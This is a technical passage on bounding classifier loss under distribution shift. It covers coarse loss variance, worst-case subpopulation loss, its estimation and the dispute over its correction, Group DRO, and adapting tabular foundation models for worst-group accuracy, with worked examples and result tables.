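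The lower figure depends on choosing the right attributes. Khani and colleagues illustrate this with people who differ in colour, height and whether they wear a hat. Every combination of colour and height has the same average loss of 0.5, so the coarse loss variance for these two attributes is zero. Yet everyone with a hat has a loss of 1. If hats become more common, the average loss rises but the coarse bound stays at 0.5. The full loss variance gives a standard deviation of 0.5, so its bound allows for the change.

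### How slowly the coarse loss variance converges

The coarse loss variance is harder to estimate than the full loss variance, because each cell's average loss has its own sampling error. Theorem 4 in the paper by Khani and colleagues limits the total error for T cells. With probability at least 1 − (T + 3)δ, the estimated coarse loss variance is within

√(2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 1)) + √((2T + 8) ln(2/δ) / n)

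of the true one. For 30 cells, as in the Income dataset, 95% confidence requires δ = 0.05/33, and ln(2/δ) is 7.19. With 10,000 cases, the two terms are 0.038 and 0.221, and their sum is about 0.26. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so the theorem provides no information at this sample size.

The error term is slightly larger, 0.32, if the two terms in the proof's last step are kept separate. The proof combines √(2T ln(2/δ) / n) and √(8 ln(2/δ) / n) under one root, which understates their total because the root of a sum is smaller than the sum of the roots. Reducing the error term to 0.01, which is still larger than the coarse loss variance in the two-group example, would take about 10 million cases.

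The typical error is probably far smaller. If all 30 cells had the same error rate of 0.14, the true coarse loss variance would be zero, and sampling noise would produce an average estimate of about 0.1204 × 29 / 10,000 = 0.00035. Noise in the cell averages also tends to raise the estimate, which makes a shift bound more cautious. But none of this guarantees a small error, and developers who need a guarantee should not rely on Theorem 4 for it.

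### When limits on group losses serve better

A guarantee for the shift bound does not require an accurate estimate of the coarse loss variance. It only requires that the measured cell losses, weighted by the new shares, are not too far below the true ones. The single margin from Hoeffding's inequality, introduced earlier for known groups, provides this. If the test cases are divided among the cells in proportion to their source shares, the sum of (new share)² / cases in that margin equals (1 + χ²) / n, so the margin is

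√(ln(1/δ) × (1 + χ²) / (2n)).

This margin no longer depends on the number of cells. As long as the new mix does not depend on the test sample, developers can add the margin to the measured average loss plus √(χ² × measured coarse loss variance). The resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any mix with the chosen χ² or less.

The table compares the options for raising B's share to 0.447. It assumes 8,000 test cases from A and 2,000 from B, measured losses equal to the true ones, and 95% confidence.

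| Method | Bound from true losses | Bound from 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loss variance | 0.354 | 0.374 |
| Coarse loss variance, with Theorem 4 (roots kept separate) | 0.189 | 0.396 |
| Separate limits for A and B | 0.189 | 0.211 |
| Coarse loss variance, with a single margin | 0.189 | 0.204 |

For the first row, developers need only an upper limit on the error rate, 0.152, because the error rate determines the variance of zero-one loss. In the second row, the theorem's error term is 0.144 even for two cells, so the upper limit on the coarse loss variance is higher than the full loss variance. The separate limits are 0.115 for A and 0.330 for B, and their weighted sum is 0.211.

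Separate limits become looser as the number of cells grows. With 30 equal cells, each limit has a margin of 0.098, while the single margin remains at 0.014. Separate limits are still the better choice when developers want to publish one set of limits, or when someone needs to know a particular group's loss. When developers have a range for each group's share, the linear programme can also exclude mixes that a limit on χ² would allow.

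All these alternatives require test data that record the attributes, and they rely on the fixed-groups assumption. The full loss variance requires only a list of individual losses, so it suits developers who don't know the relevant groups or who expect changes inside them. Its bounds are most useful when losses vary little from case to case. For example, with an average loss of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the bound at χ² = 0.382 would be 0.171.

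## Bounding the loss over every subpopulation above a chosen size

A limit on χ² restricts the average squared change in how common cases are. Developers may find it easier to limit the largest increase, for instance by assuming that no kind of case will become more than five times as common as it is in the source population. The highest average loss under this assumption equals the highest average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a fifth of the source population. For a general minimum fraction α, this quantity is the worst-case subpopulation loss, the subject of *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* by Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024).

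The two descriptions are equivalent because each limit implies the other. If a subpopulation makes up a fraction α of the source population, any kind of case is at most 1/α times as common in it as in the source, and reaches that limit when the subpopulation contains every case of that kind. Conversely, suppose a deployment population's reweighting ratio r never exceeds 1/α. If we pick each source case with probability α × r, which is at most 1, these cases make up a fraction α of the source population and have the same mix as the deployment population.

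The worst shift makes the α fraction of the source population with the highest losses 1/α times as common, so that it fills the whole new population. The worst-case loss is therefore the average loss over that fraction. In finance, this average is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and measures the risk of a portfolio.

For the ten losses used earlier (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05), the worst fifth has an average loss of 0.85. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter contains two and a half cases, so the third loss gets half weight and the average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.25) / 2.5 = 0.78.

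There is also a formula with a cut-off η, similar to the one that Duchi and Namkoong give for χ². If r is at most 1/α, then for any η,

new loss ≤ η + (1/α) × average excess over η,

where losses below η count as having no excess. With η = 0.5, two of the ten losses have an excess, of 0.4 and 0.3. The average excess is 0.07, and the bound at α = 0.2 is 0.5 + 0.07 / 0.2 = 0.85, which is exact. A cut-off of 0.2 gives a valid but useless bound of 1. The best cut-off is the loss that a fraction α of cases exceed.

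Capping r at 1/α implies a χ² limit of 1/α − 1, but the cap gives a tighter bound on the loss than that limit does. At α = 0.5, the χ² limit is 1, for which the worst-case loss was 0.602, while the cap gives 0.52, the average of the worst half of the ten losses. At α = 0.2, the two bounds are almost the same, 0.854 from the χ² limit and 0.85 from the cap.

### Why zero-one loss makes the bound depend on accuracy alone

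With zero-one loss, if the error rate e is below α, the worst α fraction of the population contains all the mistakes and some correct cases, so its average loss is e/α. If e is α or more, that fraction contains only mistakes, so its average loss is 1.

In the two-group example, e is 0.14, so the worst-case loss at α = 0.2 is 0.70. Group B makes up exactly 20% of the population, but its loss is only 0.30. Its loss would be 0.70 only if it contained every mistake, as the knapsack method assumes the worst-case subpopulation does. If retraining lowered B's loss to 0.15 and raised A's to 0.1375, the average loss would still be 0.14, so the bound would still be 0.70.

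As with MWLD over all possible groups, the bound does not depend on B, because a rule that uses the true label can pick out exactly the mistakes.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that among deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input, the one with the lowest error rate on the training data also has the lowest worst-case subpopulation loss on those data. If the lowest achievable error rate is below α, exactly the same classifiers minimize both. Otherwise, every such classifier has a worst-case loss of 1, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

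Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for limits on an f-divergence, a family of distance measures that includes χ². With zero-one loss, the worst-case error rate increases with the ordinary error rate until the worst case reaches 1. We can replace the ratios r of all the mistakes with their average, and those of all the correct cases with theirs, without changing the new error rate. Every f-divergence is an average of a convex function of r, so this averaging can't increase it. The worst case therefore needs only two ratios, one for mistakes and one for correct cases, and for a given limit the ordinary error rate alone determines them.

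Developers who choose a model's settings by its worst-case zero-one loss will therefore choose the same settings as if they had used the error rate. Training normally uses a smoother substitute for zero-one loss, but Hu and colleagues find that this doesn't solve the problem. For common substitutes, including the log loss, robust training with unlimited data and a fully flexible model can still lead to the classifier that is best for the source population. In more realistic settings with a single numerical output, any solution of the robust problem also satisfies the conditions for a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They attribute these results to the choice of loss and to f-divergence limits, which allow too wide a variety of shifts.

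Zhai and colleagues avoid the result by using randomised classifiers. In their example, each of five models is right on 90% of cases, and no two are wrong on the same case. Any single model is wrong on all of its worst tenth of cases, so its average loss there is 1. If the system picks one of the five models at random for each case, no case has an expected loss above 0.2, so the average over the worst tenth is 0.2. The overall accuracy is still 90%. But the system's expected loss on group B, or on any other group, is the average of the five models' losses on that group. Randomising lowers the bound by spreading the risk of a mistake over more cases, and it need not help any demographic group.

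### Defining subpopulations by chosen attributes

Li and colleagues' approach also works for deterministic classifiers. Developers choose a set of attributes, called Z, and consider only subpopulations that they could select using Z. Each case's own loss then matters less than its expected loss given Z, the average loss of everyone with the same attributes. The worst-case loss is the average of the highest α fraction of these expected losses.

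If Z records only whether a case belongs to A or B, the expected losses are 0.10 and 0.30. The worst 20% of the population is then group B, and the worst-case loss is 0.30 instead of 0.70. For larger fractions, it is

(0.2 × 0.30 + (α − 0.2) × 0.10) / α = 0.10 + 0.04 / α.

At α = 0.5, this gives 0.18, which equals the loss when B's share doubles to 0.4. The lower figures rely on the fixed-groups assumption, with the values of Z as the groups.

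With more than two groups, the cap on r can allow mixes that developers know to be impossible. In the three-group example, the worst permitted mix makes C twice as common and gives a loss of 0.167. A cap of 2 allows this mix, but it also allows B to double. The worst half of the population contains all of C and B and a sixth of A, so its average loss is (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.10 × 0.08) / 0.5 = 0.176.

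Leaving the label out of Z does not always avoid the problem with zero-one loss. If each input has only one true label, as Zhai and colleagues assume, and Z contains the entire input, the expected loss given Z is always 0 or 1, and the worst-case loss is again e/α. Zero-one loss is informative only if cases with the same attributes include both correct answers and mistakes.

### Estimating the worst-case loss

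When Z has only a few values, developers can measure the loss in each cell and use the single margin described earlier for known groups. The average of r² is at most 1/α, so with n test cases divided among the cells in proportion to their source shares, the margin is at most √(ln(1/δ) / (2αn)). For 10,000 cases, α = 0.2 and 95% confidence, the margin is at most 0.027, and the bound for A and B is about 0.33.

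This does not work if Z includes continuous attributes such as income or location, because most values then occur only once in the test data. Li and colleagues therefore predict the loss from Z. Their procedure has two stages, which they repeat for different parts of the data:

1. Divide the test cases into K parts, or folds, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a regression model that predicts a case's loss from its attributes. Find the cut-off that the highest α fraction of its predictions exceed.
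3. In the fold set aside, average the highest α fraction of the predicted losses.
4. Correct this average using the actual losses. For each case above the cut-off in this fold, subtract the predicted loss from the actual loss. Add up the differences, divide by α times the number of cases in the fold, and add the result to the average.
5. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the K results.

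Cross-fitting holds out one fold of the data when fitting the regression, so that the regression is evaluated only on cases it was not fitted to. Rotating the held-out fold makes use of all the data.

The correction in step 4 matters because regression models tend to pull extreme predictions toward the average. Suppose the model predicts 0.25 for B and 0.1125 for A. At α = 0.2, the average of the highest predictions is 0.25. The actual losses in B average 0.30, so the correction adds 0.05 and gives the right answer.

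In effect, the corrected estimate uses the predictions only to choose which cases belong to the worst fraction, and then measures the actual losses of those cases. Small prediction errors wrongly include only cases near the cut-off, whose expected losses are close to those of the cases they replace. A small error therefore affects few cases and changes the contribution of each only slightly, so halving the prediction error cuts the error in the estimate to about a quarter.

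Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary average, even if the largest prediction error shrinks only slightly faster than 1/n^(1/3). The theorem also requires that expected losses do not cluster exactly at the cut-off. In a simulation with α = 0.3 and samples of 1,000 to 256,000 cases, the estimates approached the true value as the samples grew.

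However, the remaining error tends to make the estimate too low, which is unsafe for a shift bound. No subpopulation of size α can have a higher expected loss than the worst one, so choosing the wrong cases can only lower the result. If a quarter of the selected cases came from A and the rest from B, the corrected estimate would be about 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.25. A larger evaluation fold would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

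The usual confidence interval covers sampling error but not a poor choice of cases. For 10,000 test cases and α = 0.2, about 2,000 cases determine the estimate, and with a loss of 0.30 its standard error is about 0.010. At α = 0.05, only 500 cases do, and the standard error doubles to 0.020. The interval is also an approximation for large samples. Li and colleagues prove bounds for finite samples too, but these are very loose. One contains a term of the form

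(2C/α) × (2K ln(2/δ) / n)^(1/4).

With 10,000 cases, two folds, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this term would be 1.96 even if the unspecified constant C were only 1. That is larger than the maximum possible loss, which is 1.

### A dispute over the correction

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, propose a similar estimator for a more general problem. They let users hold the distribution of some variables fixed while others change. For example, a hospital may order more blood tests while its mix of patients stays the same. The worst subpopulation must then have the same mix of patients as the whole population. The cut-off may differ between kinds of patient, so the method has to estimate it as a function of the fixed variables.

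Li and colleagues argue that this estimator does not appear to remove the first-order error. Their own method recalculates the best cut-off when it averages the predictions in step 3, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues use a cut-off estimated on other folds. According to Li and colleagues, the correction must then cancel errors in both the cut-off and the predicted losses, and the proof that it does so is wrong. In particular, the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivative of an optimised quantity, but the formula in question contains no optimisation.

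In their appendix, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider errors in both quantities. They argue that the effect of a small error in the cut-off vanishes because exactly a fraction α of cases lies above the true cut-off.

A simple case lets us check the estimator without relying on the disputed proof. Suppose no variables are held fixed, expected losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and α = 0.2. The true cut-off is 0.8 and the true worst-case loss is 0.9. In a very large sample, the estimator is equal to

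cut-off + (1/α) × average of (expected loss − cut-off) over the selected cases,

where cases outside the selection count as zero in the average. If the predictions are right but the cut-off is 0.82, the result is 0.82 + 5 × 0.0162 = 0.901. With a cut-off of 0.84, it is 0.904. If the cut-off is right but every prediction is too high by 0.02, the result is 0.899, and if they are too high by 0.04, it is 0.896. Doubling either error quadruples its effect, which is what a correction for first-order error should achieve.

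The same reasoning applies whenever expected losses do not cluster at the cut-off. Raising the cut-off slightly adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second, and cases that enter or leave the selection contribute almost nothing because their expected losses are close to the cut-off. The criticism of the proof is partly justified, since the proof also treats the selection rule as if it changed gradually, when each case is either in or out. But the estimator seems sound under the conditions that both papers assume.

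Those conditions fail if the attributes that may change take only a few values, because many cases then share the same expected loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle this by adding a random number between 0 and a small ε to each prediction, which changes the worst-case loss by at most ε.

### The smallest subpopulation with an acceptable loss

Developers may know the highest loss they can accept but not how far the population will shift. For such cases, Li and colleagues define α* as the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. The worst-case loss never rises as α grows, so a program can find α* by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes.

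Suppose a hospital will accept a loss of at most 0.20. For groups A and B, the worst-case loss is 0.10 + 0.04 / α, which equals 0.20 at α* = 0.4. The classifier is acceptable as long as neither group becomes more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common. At that limit, B makes up half of the population and the loss is exactly 0.20. If subpopulations could depend on the label, α* would be 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.7, and the limit would fall from 2.5 to about 1.4.

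A low α* means the classifier can tolerate a large shift. Li and colleagues call α* a certificate of robustness, but their estimate of it uses the predicted losses without the correction. With the earlier predictions of 0.25 and 0.1125, the estimate would be 0.31 instead of 0.40. The hospital would think B could safely become about 3.2 times as common, but at that share the true loss is 0.227.

A safer method is to choose several sizes in advance and calculate an upper confidence limit from the corrected estimate at each one. Developers start with the largest size and move down until a limit exceeds the acceptable loss. Their estimate of α* is the last size before that happens. The estimate is too small only if the limit is within the acceptable loss at the first size where the true loss is not, and the probability of this is at most the error probability of a single limit.

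### Choosing the attributes and the size

The choice of Z determines which shifts the bound covers. If Z contains only age, the bound allows for changes in the age mix but not for changes in the mix of incomes at each age. Adding income covers both. This never lowers the true worst-case loss, because any subpopulation that can be selected by age alone can also be selected by age and income. But each added attribute makes the loss harder to predict, and with a poor prediction the estimated worst-case loss can miss the increase. Developers should therefore include the attributes whose mix they expect to change, along with any that affect the loss and may change with them.

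Li and colleagues suggest choosing α by finding the smallest group that the model must perform well on. In a dataset of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up about 5% of the data. Setting α to 5% then covers every group that Z can define and that is at least that large.

This choice is often more cautious than necessary, because it allows the small group to become the entire population. Developers who expect no group to more than double can set α to 0.5. For groups A and B, that lowers the bound from 0.30 to 0.18. The amount of data also limits how small α can be, since a sample of 2,000 cases has only 100 in its worst 5%.

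Developers who can't settle on one size can average the worst-case losses for several sizes, giving more weight to the sizes that concern them most. Li and colleagues also consider the highest such average over a set of possible weightings. In a continuous population, with a suitable set of weightings, this highest average equals the worst-case loss under a limit on χ².

### Tests on dosing, diagnosis and satellite images

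Li and colleagues first applied their method to 4,788 patients taking warfarin. The best dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten, and a wrong dose can have serious side effects. Earlier research had found that linear regression predicted the dose at least as well on average as more complex models. Li and colleagues tested whether this was also true for the patients whose doses the models predicted worst. They compared linear regression with ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, and Z contained all the patient features in the data.

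Linear regression performed about as well as the other three models at every subpopulation size, including 5%. But at 5%, the loss was up to six times the average for the whole population. The models predict a quantity, so the problem with zero-one loss does not arise.

Subbaswamy and colleagues did use zero-one loss, in a study of models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They tested a model on 10,000 patients from one hospital, which ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients. They let the rate of test orders change but kept the distribution of age, sex and disease status fixed. These attributes do not determine whether the model is right about a patient, so the worst-case error rate depended on more than overall accuracy.

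A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation had the same rate when it made up 39% of the sample. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two hospitals in the same network, and choosing 39% required knowing the second hospital's rate of test orders.

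In the largest test, models sorted satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. Li and colleagues estimated worst-case losses on images taken up to 2013, then checked the models on images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the models were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The loss in the table is the log loss.

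| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa 2016–18 | Loss in Africa 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM training | 0.59 | 2.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 5.61 |

(IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, is a training method meant to make models more robust to shifts.)

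The four models had similar accuracy on the earlier images. DenseNet with IRM training had the lowest average loss, but it had the lowest accuracy on the later images. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case subpopulation loss, by a wider margin for smaller subpopulations. It also had the highest accuracy on the later images, overall and in Africa, where all four models were least accurate.

The worst-case losses depended heavily on the choice of Z. They were lower when Z contained only region and year than when it contained all the information recorded about each image. They rose sharply for every model when Li and colleagues added the true label to Z, because some types of land use were much harder to recognise than others.

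Li and colleagues made two further comparisons, each between a version of the CLIP model and an older model with similar accuracy and average loss. The worst-case loss at α = 0.1 was 3.47 for CLIP and 5.05 for ResNet-18 in the first pair, and 3.54 for CLIP and 6.07 for VGG-11 in the second. On the later images, CLIP was more accurate by five percentage points in the first pair and three in the second.

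The gap in worst-case loss may exaggerate the difference in robustness because of how Li and colleagues equalized the models' average losses. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average loss of about 1.6, well below the other models. Li and colleagues rescaled its confidence until its average loss matched the highest among the others. This left its accuracy unchanged but seems to have made it much less confident. Between the earlier images and the later African ones, its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points, but its loss rose by only 0.30. Its loss on a wrong answer therefore seems to have been only slightly higher than on a right one, and such a model has a low worst-case loss however its mistakes are distributed across subpopulations. Li and colleagues note that DenseNet's high losses came partly from overconfidence in its wrong answers.

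The accuracy figures do not have this problem, and they support the choice of CLIP WiSE-FT. Repeating the comparison with zero-one loss would show whether the method can identify the better model when differences in confidence do not affect the loss. Li and colleagues leave a full study of that loss to future work because its discrete values make the expected loss harder to estimate. They also found that their regression underestimated the most extreme losses, more so for DenseNet than for CLIP WiSE-FT. This error narrowed the measured gap between the two models, but in a shift bound it could make a fragile classifier look safe.

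## Training a classifier so that the bound is lower

The bounds so far apply to a fixed classifier, but developers can also train a classifier to have a lower bound. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, so a rare group influences the result only in proportion to its share of that data. The objectives below give more weight to cases that a shift could make more common.

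| Quantity to minimise | Group information needed for training |
|---|---|
| Average loss + λ × loss variance | None |
| Average loss + λ × coarse loss variance | The chosen attributes of every case |
| Highest group loss | The group of every case |
| Average loss of the worst α fraction of cases | None |

Here λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty.

### Penalties on loss variance

Khani and colleagues tested both variance penalties in 2019 by adding them to the training objective of a logistic regression. They used the log loss and calculated the variance separately for each true label:

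penalty = λ × sum over labels of (label's share × variance of the loss among cases with that label).

The coarse version first averages the losses of cases with the same label and attributes. Khani and colleagues separated the labels because some mistakes can do more harm than others. Denying a loan to someone who would repay may be worse than lending to someone who defaults, so they did not want training to equalise the two losses.

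This choice weakens the link to the shift bound. Suppose a classifier errs on 40% of positive cases and 10% of negative cases in both group A and group B. The coarse penalty is then zero, but if 20% of A and 60% of B are positive, the group losses are 0.16 and 0.28, so the average loss rises when B's share grows. Developers who want protection from that shift should calculate the coarse variance without separating the labels.

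Penalising the loss variance halved it and raised the average loss by 2–3%. Penalising the coarse loss variance halved it and raised the average loss by 1–2%. The term that the bound adds to the average loss is proportional to the square root of the variance, so halving the variance lowers that term by only 29%. If the same percentages applied to zero-one loss in the two-group example, halving the coarse variance and raising the average loss by 2% would lower the bound at χ² = 0.382 from 0.189 to 0.143 + 0.035 = 0.178.

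On the German Credit and Communities and Crime data, the penalty on loss variance could also lower the average loss, because it reduced overfitting. It did not lower the average loss on the Income and COMPAS_5 data, which have many records and few attributes.

Khani and colleagues also compared the false positive and false negative rates of black and white people in COMPAS_5. The coarse penalty cut the gap in false positive rates from 0.18 to 0.02 and the gap in false negative rates from 0.30 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 0.668 to 0.661. An earlier method by Zafar and colleagues reached gaps of 0.03 and 0.11 at the same accuracy, so the two methods performed about equally well. A method by Hardt and colleagues cut both gaps to 0.01, but its accuracy was 0.645.

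### How a smaller gap can hide a worse classifier

A variance penalty also falls if the classifier gets worse on the group with the lower loss. If A's loss rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and B's stays at 0.30, the coarse loss variance drops to zero. But the average loss rises from 0.14 to 0.30, and the new classifier is worse on every mix that contains any of A.

A strong penalty can actively push training toward such a result. Training changes a model in small steps, and each case influences a step according to its weight. In ordinary training, every case has a weight of 1. A penalty on the coarse loss variance changes the weight of cases in a group with discrepancy d to

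1 + 2λd.

With λ = 5, B has a discrepancy of 0.16 and a weight of 2.6, while A has a discrepancy of −0.04 and a weight of 0.6. If λ is more than 12.5, A's weight is negative, so training pushes up the loss on A.

Developers can avoid this by minimising the bound itself, which is the average loss plus √(χ² × coarse loss variance). The weight of a case is then

1 + √χ² × d / √(coarse loss variance).

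For χ² = 0.382, this gives 1 + 0.618 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 2.24 for B and 1 − 0.618 × 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.69 for A. These are the reweighting ratios when B's share grows from 0.2 to 0.447 and A's falls from 0.8 to 0.553. Lowering the bound therefore amounts to training on the worst mix that the bound allows, and no real mix can contain a negative amount of a group. (For very large shifts the formula can still produce negative weights. Duchi and Namkoong's formula with a cut-off does not.)

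### Group DRO

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is a method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. It allows every possible mix of the groups, and the worst of these consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The objective is therefore to

minimise, over classifiers, the highest group loss.

Training only on the worst group at each step would make the model swing back and forth, so the usual algorithm changes the weights gradually:

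1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Calculate the average loss of each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Adjust the model to lower the weighted sum of group losses, and return to step 2.

With a step size of 0.1 and losses of 0.10 and 0.30, one round moves the weights of A and B from 0.5 each to 0.495 and 0.505. If the losses did not change, B's weight would reach 0.88 after 100 rounds. In practice, the loss on B usually falls as its weight grows, so the weights change more slowly.

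Small groups need extra care because a flexible model can memorise their few training cases. Kim and colleagues use a version that adjusts each group's loss by 5/√n, where n is the number of cases in the group. The adjustment is 0.5 for a group of 100 and 0.17 for a group of 900. It acts like a margin for sampling error and makes training more conservative for small groups.

Group DRO can be too pessimistic when developers know limits on the new shares. Suppose they can replace the original classifier with one whose losses are 0.22 on A and 0.25 on B. Group DRO would select the replacement, because its highest group loss is 0.25 instead of 0.30. But if B's share is at most 0.4, the replacement's bound is 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.232, compared with 0.18 for the original. The replacement has the lower loss only if B makes up more than about 71% of the population. Developers who know the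 limits should search only the permitted mixes in each round, using the linear programme described earlier.

### Adapting a tabular foundation model

Much recent work on this problem starts from large pretrained models rather than logistic regression. TabPFN, for example, predicts the label of a new case by comparing it with the labelled examples in its context. It gives each example a weight, and the probability of a label is the total weight of the examples with that label.

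This can fail for rare groups. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, TabPFN was right on only about 31% of cases in the worst group. The simulation has a yes-or-no attribute that agrees with the label in two majority groups and disagrees with it in two minority groups. The model gets two inputs, one that depends only on the attribute and one that depends only on the label. When the majority groups supply 90% of the training data, a model can do well by guessing the label from the attribute.

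A classifier that used only the second input would be about 80% accurate in every group, because that input lies on average 0.5 to the correct side of the decision boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The low accuracy on minority groups was therefore avoidable.

For a typical minority case, TabPFN gave 23% of its weight to examples from the same group. Kim and colleagues raised this to 56% by retraining a small network that adjusts the weights. For majority cases, the figure fell from 97% to 64%. The network has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model, and they kept the other parameters fixed.

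The method uses TabPFN's internal representations of the training cases to cluster the cases within each label. It then applies Group DRO to these clusters as if they were the groups, so it does not need true group labels.

Kim and colleagues tested it on five datasets, with tasks such as predicting credit card defaults and online purchases, and on US census data from three states. They defined the real groups by combining a yes-or-no attribute with the true label, so each attribute gave four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the worst of the four groups, averaged over attributes. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

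| Model | Training or data | Mean group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, census data within states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Ordinary | 72.1 | 44.7 | 63.7 |
| Small neural network | Worst tail | 69.1 | 45.6 | 66.4 |
| Small neural network | Reweighting by density | 70.8 | 51.7 | 69.0 |
| Small neural network | Group DRO, true groups | 76.5 | 71.8 | 78.0 |
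| TabPFN | No adaptation | 73.8 | 47.9 | 66.8 |
| TabPFN | Group DRO, inferred groups | 79.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| TabPFN | Group DRO, true groups | 79.3 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| TabICL | All training data as context | 73.6 | 47.5 | 66.8 |
| TabICL | Context balanced by true groups | 80.1 | 72.0 | 76.1 |

The gain on the five datasets came from the objective rather than from further training. Kim and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% with Group DRO, but only 47.3% when they retrained the same small network to minimise the average loss. Retraining all of TabPFN in the ordinary way gave 48.0%, or 48.4% with the two labels weighted equally.

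Mean group accuracy gives the four groups equal weight, so it is not the accuracy at the source mix. In the online shopping data, about 85% of visits end without a purchase, so a classifier that finds more purchases can gain in both columns while making more mistakes overall. To learn whether the bound has fallen, developers must combine the group losses with the group shares they expect.

### When inferred groups help and when they hurt

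Group DRO with inferred groups did almost as well as with true groups on the five datasets, but not on the census data. In Massachusetts, using inferred groups lowered TabPFN's worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%, while using true groups raised it to 79.3%. When Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan, inferred groups lowered it from 71.9% to 66.4%, while true groups raised it to 76.4%. Inferred groups also did badly in both tests with the other four pretrained models that Kim and colleagues adapted. They suggest that the clusters may not have matched the real groups.

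The number of clusters also affects worst-group accuracy, which on the five datasets was 72.6% with two clusters per label and 61.4% with eight. On the census data within states, it stayed between 71% and 73%.

BPA, one of the older methods in the comparison, narrowed the gap between mean and worst-group accuracy but made the classifier worse. It also infers groups by clustering, then gives more weight to clusters that are small or have a high loss. In Arizona, the gap was 17.8 percentage points for the ordinary neural network and 8.8 for BPA. But worst-group accuracy was lower with BPA (54.4%, compared with 59.4% for the ordinary network), and so was mean group accuracy (63.3%, compared with 77.2%).

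*ProME* infers groups from the model it is training. For each case, it measures how much closer the model's representation is to the average for the correct label than to the average for the other label. It splits the training data at the median of this measure. Cases where a shortcut fails, such as a water bird photographed on land, are more likely to fall in the lower half. Training then penalises the model for relying on patterns that differ between the halves.

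ProME's reported worst-group accuracy averages 87.0% across image and text benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Most of the figures for earlier methods come from those methods' original papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gain. ProME also needs group labels in the validation data, which it uses to refit the last layer and choose among versions of the model.

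*ProME* gives a theoretical condition for inferred groups to be useful. If the total variation distance between a true group and an inferred one is at most ρ, and the loss runs from 0 to 1, the true group's loss exceeds the inferred group's by at most ρ. For example, if the inferred group's loss is 0.25 and ρ is 0.1, the true group's loss is at most 0.35. However, checking ρ requires some cases with true group labels.

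### Allocating data and reweighting cases

Developers who have group labels can sometimes improve a model without changing its parameters. TabICL, like TabPFN, predicts from a context of labelled examples. Kenfack and colleagues (2026) choose these examples so that each group appears equally often. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this method raised TabICL's worst-group accuracy on the five datasets from 47.5% to 72.0%, about as much as Group DRO achieved with the other models.

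Balancing can discard most of the training data when a group is very rare. If a training set of 2,000 cases has only 100 from each of two minority groups, a context with equal numbers from four groups can contain at most 400 different cases. Developers can avoid discarding the rest by collecting more cases from the minority groups. How they choose examples also matters. Another version of Kenfack and colleagues' method chooses examples whose sensitive attribute is hard to predict, and its worst-group accuracy was only 40.7%.

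Developers who don't have group labels can reweight individual cases. The method in the "reweighting by density" row, which Tong and colleagues published in 2025, sets each case's weight using an estimate of how common similar cases are. Compared with training a neural network in the ordinary way, it raised worst-group accuracy by 7 percentage points on the five datasets and lowered mean group accuracy by about 1 point.

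Training on the worst tail needs even less information. Using the cut-off formula from the previous section, the objective is to

minimise, over classifiers and cut-offs η, η + (1/α) × average excess loss over η.

Developers have to use a smoother loss because with zero-one loss this objective often only rewards overall accuracy. Even with a smoother loss, worst-group accuracy on the five datasets rose by less than 1 percentage point, and mean group accuracy fell by 3 points.

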